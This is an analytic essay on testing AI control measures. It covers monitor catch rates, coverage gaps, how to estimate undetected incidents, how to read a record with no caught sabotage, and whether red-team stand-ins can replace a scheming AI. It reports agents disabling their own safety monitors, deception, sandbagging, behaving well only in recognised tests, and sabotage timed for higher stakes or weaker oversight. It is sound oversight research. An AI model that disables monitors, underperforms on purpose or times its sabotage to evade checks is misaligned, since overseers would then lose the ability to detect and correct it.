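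It is also hard to tell whether an agent made a mistake or deliberately deceived people. In the most serious case, the agent appears to have decided that two real software developers were part of the test, which would make its choice of target an error. But it also denied wrongdoing when another person challenged it. An agent can be mistaken about the situation and still deceive people deliberately, so the log should record error and deception in separate entries.

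AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July. The runs had begun on 25 July, so some of the activity could have been up to three days old by then. For the harm prediction, the developer needs the time from the act to the response, and that hour is only the last part of it.

### Coverage at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, and estimated that only 75% to 94% of the relevant internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA and The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. With coverage in that range and its other rates unchanged, the invented developer would have a catch rate between 54% and 68%. A rate of 54% would contradict the registered prediction, but 68% would not. These catch rates are upper limits if some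 eligible traffic doesn't reach the monitor.

A coverage figure measured in July may also be wrong by October if agents disable monitoring, as OpenAI's did during coding work. According to the Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, the company had not determined whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or inclined to evade monitoring. A developer can correct its coverage figure without knowing why its agents disabled monitoring, but it should not settle on an attacker model until it does.

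### Estimating how many incidents nobody found

Some incidents come to light very late, and others presumably remain undiscovered. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, two of which it had rated critical but did not discover or disclose until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many animals in a second catch have marks. The method, capture–recapture, also works for incidents if the developer has two separate ways of finding them. Suppose its monitoring process finds 20 incidents in a year and reports from outside organisations reveal 15, with six in common. The monitoring process found six of the 15 incidents that outsiders reported, or 40%. If it found 40% of all incidents, the total is

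20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

Together the two routes found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different incidents, so both missed the other 21.

The 40% also estimates the catch rate for these incidents, and it requires no planted cases. But six out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 68%, so this result would not refute the predicted 64.8%. A standard 95% interval for the total number of incidents runs from roughly 35 to 80.

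Dependence between the routes can cause a larger error. The calculation assumes that outsiders are equally likely to report an incident whether or not the monitoring process found it. Let *θ* be the odds that the second route finds an incident if the first found it, divided by the odds if the first missed it. Fourteen incidents came only from the first route and nine only from the second, so the number that both missed is

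*θ* × (14 × 9) / 6 = 21*θ*.

| *θ* | Missed by both | Total | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 7 | 36 | People don't report what the monitor has already flagged |
| 1 | 21 | 50 | The routes are independent |
| 3 | 63 | 92 | Both routes find blatant incidents more easily than subtle ones |
| 10 | 210 | 239 | Both routes rely on the same incomplete records |

The same 29 incidents are consistent with every row. The developer can't work out *θ* from them, because that would require knowing how many incidents both routes missed.

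Positive dependence is the more dangerous kind because it makes the safeguards look better than they are. In the earlier invented example, agents misbehaved in 100 transcripts, the monitor flagged 50, and employees reported ten, all of which the monitor had also flagged. Capture–recapture estimates a total of 50 × 10 / 10 = 50, so the monitor appears to have missed nothing when it actually missed half.

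Searching old transcripts is a second way to find incidents. It takes few resources and can cover a long period. AISI has scanned around 40,000 transcripts from past evaluations since its July incident. But a search, like a monitor that reads transcripts, will miss any act the transcripts don't show. Network alerts, like the one that led AISI to its July incident, can reveal such acts. So can reports from victims, and NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers set up a channel to receive them. Victims can't report sabotage that stays inside the company, such as an altered research result.

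The two routes must also count incidents in the same units. If the monitoring team logs an attack by 700 agents as 700 incidents and Hugging Face reports it as one, the overlap between their records is meaningless. To estimate how many incidents nobody found, the developer should count a coordinated attack as one incident and record the number of agents separately.

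## Interpreting a record with no caught sabotage

Capture–recapture works only if both routes found at least some of the same incidents. A developer may have none to compare, because its safeguards have caught plenty of unauthorised shortcuts but never any sabotage. It is tempting to treat such a record as good news. But

expected catches = attempts × catch rate,

and the product is near zero if either factor is. The AI may never have attempted sabotage, or it may have attempted it many times while the safeguards missed nearly everything.

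### Six quiet months

Suppose an AI attempts sabotage at random times, once a month on average. If the catch rate is 64.8%, the developer should expect 6 × 0.648 ≈ 3.9 catches in six months, and the chance of no catches is e^(−3.9), or about 2%. If the true catch rate is only 5%, the expected number is 0.3 and the chance of no catches is about 74%.

An AI that never attempts sabotage always has a clean record. Six months without a catch therefore favour "no attempts" over "monthly attempts" by about 49 to one if the catch rate is 64.8%, but by only 1.35 to one if it is 5%. At the 5% rate, it would take about six and a half years without a catch to reach 49 to one.

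The developer can't tell from the number of catches alone whether the AI rarely attempts sabotage or the safeguards usually miss it. One attempt a year at a 64.8% catch rate and 13 attempts a year at a 5% catch rate both produce about 0.65 catches a year, so even a long record wouldn't distinguish them. Yet about 0.35 attempts a year go uncaught in the first case and more than 12 in the second. The developer has to estimate the catch rate from another source, such as planted test cases, and the estimate has to apply to the attacks the AI would really make. The safeguards in an earlier example caught only 15% of subtle planted cases. At that rate, an AI that attempted subtle sabotage an average of once a month would have a 41% chance of going six months without being caught.

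### The rule of three

A clean record can't show that the rate of sabotage is zero, but it does limit how high the rate could plausibly be. Suppose each of *n* tasks has the same small probability *q* of containing an attempt that the safeguards catch, independently of the others. The chance of no catches is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*nq*).

The highest *q* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record satisfies e^(−*nq*) = 0.05, which gives *nq* ≈ 3, or *q* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, its rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

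Zero catches in a million tasks therefore limits caught attempts to about 3 per million. Dividing by the catch rate gives the limit for all attempts:

| Catch rate | Highest plausible rate of attempts, per million tasks | Of these, uncaught |
|---|---|---|
| 64.8% | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 20 | 17 |
| 5% | 60 | 57 |

If each transcript in the running example is one task, a million clean tasks covers only ten weeks of the agents' work. At that pace, 4.6 attempts per million tasks would amount to 24 a year. Ruling out even ten attempts a year would take about 24 weeks without catching an attempt.

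The calculation assumes that every task is equally likely to contain an attempt, that attempts are independent, and that the catch rate applies to the attempts the AI would make. A patient attacker violates all three assumptions. It picks its tasks, it may run as thousands of copies following the same plan, and it prefers work where safeguards are weak.

Suppose an AI would attempt sabotage only in tasks that let it influence the training of its successor, and that these make up one task in 100,000. A million tasks include only ten of them, and the other 999,990 provide no evidence about how often the AI attempts sabotage in those ten. Zero catches in ten tasks is compatible with a catch in up to 26% of such tasks (calculated exactly, because the 3/*n* approximation is poor for small *n*). At a catch rate of 64.8%, the AI could be attempting sabotage in up to 40% of them.

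### Deterrence and delay

A record with no caught sabotage is even harder to interpret if the AI adjusts its behavior to the safeguards. In the simple attacker model, the AI attempts sabotage only when the catch rate is below *g*/(*g* + *L*), which was 20% in the first example. A developer with a catch rate of 64.8% would therefore predict no attempts and no catches. A clean record would be poor confirmation of that prediction, because a monitor with no working connection to the agents' logs would produce the same record.

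The number of catches can fall as the safeguards improve. With a 15% catch rate, the AI in that example finds sabotage worthwhile, and if it makes an attempt every month, the safeguards catch about 1.8 attempts a year. Raising the catch rate to 64.8% reduces catches to zero because the AI stops trying. Switching the monitor off also reduces them to zero. A broken monitor might still deter the AI until it finds out that the monitor is broken.

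An AI may also be waiting for a better opportunity. Rearranging the threshold shows how large a gain it would take to make the AI strike:

*g* > *Lc*/(1 − *c*).

With *L* = 4, the AI attempts sabotage for any gain above 1 when the catch rate is 20%, but only for a gain above about 7.4 when the catch rate is 64.8%. Suppose routine coding offers this AI a gain of 1, and a role in training its successor offers 10. At either catch rate, it won't attempt sabotage in routine coding, so its record there will be spotless. If the developer gives it the training role because of that record, it will attempt sabotage unless the catch rate there is above 10/14, or about 71%.

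To see how little six quiet months settle, suppose an assessor starts with five explanations and considers each 20% likely.

| Explanation | Chance of six months without a catch | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has no inclination to sabotage | 100% | 27% |
| The safeguards deter it | 100% | 27% |
| It is waiting for higher stakes | 100% | 27% |
| It makes monthly attempts, and the catch rate is 5% | 74% | 20% |
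| It makes monthly attempts, and the catch rate is 64.8% | 2% | 0.5% |

The absence of caught sabotage practically eliminates the last explanation and barely affects the others. If planted test cases then show that the catch rate is close to 64.8%, and the AI's own attacks would be no harder to catch, the fourth explanation is eliminated too. The remaining three each end up with a probability of one third and stay there however long the record continues, because under all three, no sabotage would ever be caught.

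A long clean record encourages a developer to cut back its monitoring and give its agents more access, but the effects of those decisions depend on why the record is clean. If the developer cut back monitoring, an AI with no inclination to sabotage would carry on as before, while one that monitoring had deterred might attempt sabotage. An AI that was waiting for higher stakes might attempt it once it had more access.

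### Failure-free hours in safety-critical software

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants have long faced the statistical part of this problem, though without an adversary. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked whether operating experience could ever show that software meets such a requirement.

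They assume that the software fails at a constant but unknown rate, and start with an observer who considers every rate equally likely. After *t₀* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

The software therefore has a 50% chance of running without a failure for as long again as it already has. To give it a 50% chance of lasting a billion more hours, this observer would need to see a billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 copies about 114 years of continuous operation.

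Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting point is rather unrealistic, since engineers usually have some reason to trust their software. They therefore consider an engineer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that the software has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the engineer has to believe before the test that the chance is already 46%, because 1,000 hours without a failure raise it by only four percentage points.

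Other evidence, such as a development method's track record, still leaves doubt about whether a program is reliable enough. If a method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable programs in *n* attempts, and all success rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five successes in five attempts, that probability is about 86%, which leaves a one-in-seven chance that the next program won't be reliable enough.

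Fixing faults as they appear also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure grew about 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault. A blue team that patches its monitor after every missed attack should likewise expect to remove the common weaknesses early and be left with the rare ones.

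Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even if engineers achieved ultra-high reliability, they would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. They recommended designing systems so that nobody has to rely on a claim of such reliability. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

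A few hundred red-team attempts are enough to test a catch rate of 64.8%, which is far from ultra-high. Claims about how rarely the AI attempts sabotage are harder to test. To show with 95% confidence that an AI attempts sabotage less than once in ten years, a developer with this catch rate would need to go about 46 years without catching an attempt.

The developer's record is also less reliable than the aircraft engineer's, because people notice when flight software fails catastrophically, whereas uncaught sabotage doesn't appear in the record. After six months with no caught sabotage, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance of catching none in the next six months, but sabotage could still occur undetected in that time.

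### Starting from the worst prior

In the million-hour example, the conclusion came almost entirely from what the engineer believed beforehand (the prior). Few assessors could defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, as described in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), requires only the few beliefs that an assessor will assert. The result is then calculated from the prior that is least favourable to the system among all those compatible with these beliefs.

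Suppose an assessor claims only a 50% chance that a system will never fail, and the system then runs for one period without a failure. How likely is it to get through a second period of the same length?

If the system does have a fault, let *x* be its chance of getting through one period. Before any testing, the probability of surviving one period is 0.5 + 0.5*x*, and the probability of surviving two is 0.5 + 0.5*x*². The chance of surviving the second, given that it survived the first, is therefore

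(0.5 + 0.5*x*²) / (0.5 + 0.5*x*) = (1 + *x*²) / (1 + *x*).

The assessor has not specified *x*, so the method uses the value that minimizes the probability of surviving another period. That value is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, which gives a probability of 0.83. The minimum falls at an intermediate value because a much worse system would probably have failed already and a much better one would probably survive again. The assessor could initially guarantee only a 50% chance of surviving a period of this length, and can now claim at least 83%.

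*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. The operator starts on a small scale and uses the record of safe driving to justify a larger one. In one case from an earlier version, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), the assessor is 90% confident that the system never fails. After one period without a failure, the chance of getting through the next five without one is at least 94%.

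For sabotage, the update has to allow for attempts that nobody catches. Suppose the assessor asserts a 50% chance that the AI never attempts sabotage, and assumes that otherwise it does so at a constant, unknown rate. If *x* is now the chance that such an AI makes no attempt in one period, the probability of no attempts in the next period, after one without a catch, is

(1 + *x*^(1 + *c*)) / (1 + *x*^*c*).

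The table gives the lowest value this can take.

| Catch rate | Worst-case chance of no attempts in the next period |
|---|---|
| 100% | 83% |
| 64.8% | 78% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 0% | 50% |

With a catch rate of zero, the assessor learns nothing and stays at 50%. The same happens with a perfect catch rate if the assessor stops assuming a constant rate of sabotage. In the worst case, the AI then behaves throughout the first period and commits sabotage in the second, so its record from the first period is identical to a harmless AI's.

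Researchers have relaxed some of the method's other assumptions. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lets assessors include their doubts about whether tests are independent, which would be useful for agents that copy one another. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure. Neither extension should reassure a developer whose AI may be waiting until testing is over to attempt sabotage, because allowing for correlated failures does not account for deliberate timing.

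### When the developer replaces the model

One objection to these calculations is that the AI doesn't stay the same for long enough. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in about seven months. In the running example, ruling out ten attempts a year takes 24 weeks with no caught sabotage, and by then the developer may well have replaced the model. Littlewood and Strigini raised a similar doubt about conventional software in 1993. Nobody could convincingly measure how similar two programs were, so nobody could say how much of one program's record applied to the next.

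Assessors reply that some of the old evidence can still count, provided they state how confident they are that the new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced…*, work out the consequences. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the highest expected probability of failure compatible with these beliefs is

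1 − (0.90 − 0.01)(1 − 0.001) ≈ 0.11.

Nearly all of this comes from the assessor's doubts, 10% about the replacement and 1% about the old system. In the worst case, the doubts don't overlap and the new system always fails if either one is justified. Ten tests of the new system without a failure lower the figure to about 0.5%, and 1,000 lower it to about 0.1%. More tests can't lower it below 0.1%, because the assessor never ruled out that both systems fail once in 1,000 demands. If the assessor also asserts a 50% chance that the old system never fails, 10,000 tests without a failure lower the figure to about 0.004%.

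Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the probabilities assigned to the old system's failure rates, unchanged, as the prior for the new one. This shortcut is too optimistic, though it looks cautious, even if the new system is certain to be at least as good. With one of their priors, the worst-case figure after 100,000 clean tests is about three times what the shortcut gives.

A developer can use the reply more easily for its catch rate than for its attempt rate. Within weeks of replacing the model, it can plant new test cases in the style of the new agents and measure a fresh catch rate. Testing the attempt rate requires occasions on which the AI would attempt sabotage if it were ever going to, and a thousand routine tasks may not include one. The developer would also have to defend its confidence that a more capable AI is no more inclined to sabotage than its predecessor. If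 it can defend only 50% confidence instead of 90%, the worst-case figure before any new tests is 51% instead of 11%, and a longer clean record for the old model would hardly change that.

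## Whether a control model can be tested without a scheming AI

A developer can measure a catch rate within weeks of replacing its model only because someone other than a scheming AI makes the attempts. Sceptics object that nobody has tested the prediction on a scheming AI, the kind of attacker it is meant to cover. Defenders reply that the prediction is about what an attacker can do, and that a red team can have the same abilities as a scheming AI without sharing its motives.

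### Ability without the motive

The defenders' argument starts from a formula in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*. It splits the probability that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome into three factors:

P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes).

According to the paper, the science behind the middle factor is too immature to support a safety argument on its own. A developer can do without it if safeguards keep the last factor small. For example, if the last factor is below 1%, the product is also below 1%, whatever the other two are.

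The last factor concerns an AI that is already trying to cause harm, so testing it requires an attacker that tries to do so. A monitor that reads transcripts sees what an agent did, and an edit that corrupts a research result is the same edit whether the agent made it out of hostility or on the red team's orders. The claim under test is therefore that if an AI of this ability attempted sabotage here, whatever its motive, the safeguards would catch it 64.8% of the time.

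This works only if the red team can find the attacks that a scheming AI would find. The same paper assumes that the red team is better at subverting the safeguards than the AI. That assumption can fail if the stand-in is too weak, holds back, or makes mistakes that a scheming AI wouldn't make.

### Weak stand-ins

If the AI is the developer's most capable, no stronger AI is available to attack the safeguards. The red team's advantage then has to come from human help, extra time, special training or knowledge of the safeguards, and nobody knows exactly how well these substitute for a stronger AI.

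The developer can at least test how the catch rate depends on the attacking model's ability. Suppose three successive models attack the same safeguards with the same help, and the safeguards catch 82%, 74% and 66% of their attempts. The developer could register a prediction of about 58% for the fourth model. A result near 58% would support using the trend for the fifth model, though not for one that is far more capable.

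Such a comparison has to measure ability rather than willingness. *SchemeArena* (2026), a set of stress tests for AI agents, measures the two separately. It studies propensity by looking at the conditions under which agents scheme voluntarily, and capability by giving agents guidance and looking at which factors let them succeed. A control exercise needs the guided version. The agents tested include o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are well behind current models, so a developer would want to borrow the design rather than the results.

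### Stand-ins that hold back

Suppose the safeguards would catch 50% of an AI's best attempts. As a red teamer, the AI makes deliberately clumsy attempts 30% of the time, and the safeguards catch all of those. The measured catch rate is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65,

which looks like a confirmation of the predicted 64.8%. An AI without hidden goals has no obvious reason to do this, but a scheming AI does. Using the developer's own model as the attacker is therefore least reliable when the model really is a schemer.

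Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team train five models for a blue team to examine. Two of the models underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the red team could give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

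After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Coin flips would do as badly as the first result or worse 19% of the time, and as badly as the second or worse 50% of the time, so the game doesn't show that the blue team was worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models (including five from a practice game) and a single blue team are too few to estimate detection rates.

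Removing the underperformance was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct answer from the test restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so improvement wasn't a reliable sign of sandbagging. That may not matter for a control exercise, because the red team needs an attacker at full strength and doesn't have to know whether it was underperforming before.

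It is less clear that this remedy would work for sabotage. The tests in the game had clear correct answers, and training on tests other than the one in question failed. Taylor and colleagues add that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform because of their own goals. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, the training examples also have to come from a source at least as capable as the model at its best, and they have to suit the model's strengths. A model that is best at solving physics problems by simulation could get worse if all the examples use algebra. In a task with hundreds of steps, the model might also notice that it is in an unfamiliar situation and start underperforming again.

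Comparing successive models provides a warning sign with little extra work. If the safeguards catch 82%, 74% and 66% of attempts by three models and then 85% by a more capable fourth, the developer should suspect that the fourth is holding back before concluding that the safeguards have improved.

### Stand-ins that fail differently

Researchers also train models, called model organisms, to have a particular fault. These models show the fault without being instructed to each time. But the training can leave traces that a naturally scheming AI would not have, and a monitor may be detecting those traces rather than the fault.

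Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven methods for each quirk. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to discover the quirks with tools that read a model's internal activity.

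With one tool, an AI investigator identified the quirk an average of 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. The training method that produced the most readable models also varied by quirk. If the example's monitor relied on such a tool and these figures were its flag rates, the catch rate would be 33% with directly trained stand-ins and 13% with stand-ins trained by imitation. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were benign, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger models. The tools also read internal activity, so the results are weaker evidence about monitors that read transcripts.

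*How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends training such models against several criteria at once, then checking that their reasoning and internal activity look natural. A developer could also use stand-ins from several training methods and report the catch rate for each method separately, because an average would depend on which methods the developer chose.

Some misbehaviour arises without anyone specifying it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as broad, coherent misbehaviour that results from narrow training. A model trained on one kind of bad material also behaves badly elsewhere. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three models, trained narrowly on medicine, finance and sports respectively. On prompts outside those subjects, 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their replies were misaligned.

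These models are useful for checking whether a monitor recognises misbehaviour that no red team scripted. They are poor substitutes for an attacker that waits for a good opportunity, because a model that misbehaves in more than a quarter of its replies is not waiting for one.

### When recognising a test matters

An AI that can tell a test from real work could behave well in the test and sabotage only the real work. Williams and colleagues, who forecast ChatGPT's misbehaviour by simulating its deployment, also tested whether a separate copy of GPT-5.2 could tell which records of the model's behaviour came from tests. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, depending on the type of evaluation, compared with 5.4% of real traffic. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real traffic. Most of the traditional tests seemed to be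 recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

Suppose an AI would sabotage one in 100 of the tasks that such a detector classifies as real, and no others. On average, it would make about 9.5 attempts in 1,000 real tasks but at most 0.11 in 1,000 traditional tests, so the developer would probably see none in testing.

That calculation assumes that the AI would think to ask. Williams and colleagues also measured how often a model notices its own situation unprompted, which is different from sorting other people's transcripts on request, as the detector does. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 stated in its reasoning that it was undergoing such a test in 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. The model therefore recognised tests unprompted much less often than the detector's figures suggest, though it could also have recognised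 a test without mentioning it.

How much it matters that an attacker can recognise a test depends on who or what stands in for the scheming AI. A person or an AI told to attack already knows that it is in a test, and this knowledge changes the catch rate only if the attacker wants to hold back. For a specially trained model, the developer has to check that the test contains the conditions that trigger the trained behaviour. Recognition undermines the test most when the developer gives an AI no instructions and watches whether it takes a tempting opportunity, because a scheming AI would then want to behave well. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* describes searches for bad behaviour as a useful part of a larger plan, but expresses doubt that they can show that a model isn't scheming.

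The monitor is also an AI, and if it is scheming, it could flag planted test cases and let real sabotage through. Planted cases that are hard to distinguish from live work therefore protect against a dishonest monitor as well as against reviewers who read more carefully during a test.

### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt much of the evidence that current AI systems scheme at all. They compare it with the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that Nim's trainers had been unconsciously prompting him.

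Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, often lacking hypotheses and control conditions, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated terms. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and it did, which may only show that models follow instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted unexpected moves as hacks, though these might just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues also object to elaborate scenarios that leave a model few ethical ways to reach its goal, because these reveal little about how often it would act unethically elsewhere.

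Most of this weakens claims about propensity, including a control model's attempt rate. It weakens the catch rate much less. An attacker that is only following instructions can still test the catch rate, just as a government auditor can test a checkpoint by carrying a mock weapon through it without being a terrorist.

However, the demand for control conditions does apply to the catch rate. An attacker's instructions can affect its transcripts in ways unrelated to sabotage, for instance by making its reasoning stilted. The developer could give other agents equally long and unusual instructions to do something harmless. If the monitor flags 80% of the attacks and 30% of these harmless transcripts, compared with 1% of ordinary work, it is partly detecting the strange instructions.

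Defenders of research on scheming accept that claims about propensity need experimental controls, because anyone can produce a propensity by instructing a model to have it. They regard controls as less important in red-teaming, where a single failure can refute a claim that a model always behaves well. They are right about universal claims, but a few striking misses wouldn't refute a predicted rate of 64.8%.

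The two sides disagree most about language. Summerfield and colleagues think it is misleading to write that a model "pretends" or "understands", because a model can play many characters, much as an actor can play a gangster without being one. Defenders reply that users and developers deal with the character, so its goals matter even if the underlying model has none. A catch rate is the same on either view, because it measures how often the safeguards catch acts such as corrupting a research result, even if the model is only playing a saboteur.

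Another response to the critique is to look for scheming outside the laboratory. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, share several of these criticisms of the experiments. They analysed more than 183,420 transcripts posted on X and identified 698 scheming-related incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents grew 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing scheming grew 1.7-fold.

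These incidents show that some of the behaviour occurs in real use, but we can't calculate an attempt rate from them because the number of harmless interactions is unknown. The increase may partly reflect wider use of agents. "Scheming-related" also includes open disobedience. Like METR's catalogue, the collection leaves out any behaviour that stayed hidden.

### Agents that nobody told to attack

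The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 come closer to natural test cases, because they had no orders to attack and had to get past real safeguards. The objection that stand-ins only do as they are told therefore doesn't apply to them. Their attack is better evidence about coverage, coordination between agents and the accuracy of their records than anything a red team could stage, because few people would have thought to stage an attack like it.

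They are much less informative about the catch rate for scheming. The agents were mainly trying to trick an automated scorer, and an agent pursuing a better score may put less effort into deceiving people than one pursuing a long-term plan.

Still, such incidents could help check the instructed stand-ins. Suppose a developer collects 100 cases in which its agents broke rules without being told to, then instructs agents to commit the same 100 violations in similar tasks. A monitor tuned on neither set flags 80 of the instructed cases and 62 of the originals. Chance would rarely produce an 18-point gap, so the developer should conclude that instructed violations are easier to detect, and should lower its predicted flag rate. The true gap may be larger, because the originals exclude violations that nobody noticed.

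### What a failed prediction refutes

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. The claim that all swans are white rules out black swans, so one black swan refutes it, but no number of white swans proves it. The claim that an AI never attempts sabotage has the same form. One confirmed attempt would refute it, but a clean record may hardly support it, as the example of the six quiet months showed.

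A catch rate is harder to refute because it is a probability. With a true rate of 64.8%, even 100 misses in a row are possible, although the chance is about 10⁻⁴⁵. Popper proposed that scientists adopt a rule for treating sufficiently improbable results as refutations, and the ranges in the developer's registration are such a rule.

Pierre Duhem argued in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because every prediction also relies on other assumptions, including some about the instruments. A wrong prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that people can keep any belief despite contrary evidence if they change enough of their other beliefs.

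A developer whose safeguards catch only 50 of 100 attempts can keep the control model and revise other beliefs instead. The logs may have been incomplete, some of the attempts may not have been real attacks, or the red team may have known more than an AI could. When the test doesn't include a scheming AI, the developer can always use the excuse that a real one would have behaved differently.

Some such excuses are correct, so forbidding them would be wrong. Astronomers found Neptune after proposing that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off the orbit Newton's theory predicted. They later explained Mercury's deviations the same way, but that planet didn't exist. Imre Lakatos, in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), judged repairs to a theory by whether they predict something new that turns out to be true. He called a theory degenerating if it survives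 only through repairs that predict nothing new.

The developer could argue that only 50 attempts were caught because logs were missing. If the model's other rates are right, coverage must have been about 69%, since 0.69 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.50. In that case, about 31 of the 100 attempts never reached the monitor, and connecting the logs should restore the catch rate to about 65% against another fresh red team. The developer could check both predictions, and either could turn out to be wrong. The objection that a real AI wouldn't attack like that yields no predictions until the developer says which attacks a real AI would make and how often the safeguards would catch them.

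Lakatos gave no firm rule for when to abandon a degenerating theory. A company that wants to deploy its AI could keep repairing its control model indefinitely, so it makes sense to set a limit beforehand, such as the withdrawal zone in the three-zone rule.

### Severe tests

A model can also pass a test too easily. Deborah Mayo, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), argues that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false.

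Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards catch 65% of attempts, runs a test of 20 attempts, and will reject the claim if the safeguards catch nine or fewer. If the claim is true, the developer will wrongly reject it about 5% of the time. If the true rate is only 50%, the safeguards will still catch ten or more about 59% of the time, so the false claim will usually pass. The table compares this with a test of 200 attempts, where the developer rejects the claim at 118 or fewer catches and the risk of rejecting a true claim is about the same.

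| True catch rate | Chance that the 65% claim passes, 20 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 95% | 95% |
| 60% | 87% | 59% |
| 50% | 59% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 24% | under 0.1% |
| 30% | 5% | under 0.1% |

Passing the small test is good evidence that the catch rate is above 30%, but poor evidence that it is above 50%. Passing the larger test practically rules out a catch rate of 50%, but it is as poor at ruling out 60% as passing the small test is at ruling out 50%.

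More attempts make the test more severe only for claims about the attackers who took part. Suppose the safeguards catch 65% of the stand-ins' attempts but would catch 30% of a scheming AI's. The claim would pass about 95% of the time with either 20 or 200 attempts, although it is badly wrong about the scheming AI. To test the claim about a scheming AI more severely, the developer needs stronger and more varied attackers. Each attacker that fails to push the catch rate below 65% rules out another way the claim could be false, but the developer can't be sure that its stand-ins have covered every way.

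### Open systems and adequate models

Earth scientists had a similar argument about models of groundwater and climate. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that a model of a natural system cannot be validated. Natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always affect the outcome. Different models can also give the same results, so agreement with observations doesn't show which of them is right. Oreskes et al. accept that successful predictions confirm a model, but only partially.

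Both points apply to control models. Agents get new tools and reviewers change jobs, so live operation is an open system. Testing the parts separately can reveal that a model predicts the right catch rate from incorrect parts, but two models could match on every part the developer can measure and still give different predictions for a scheming AI.

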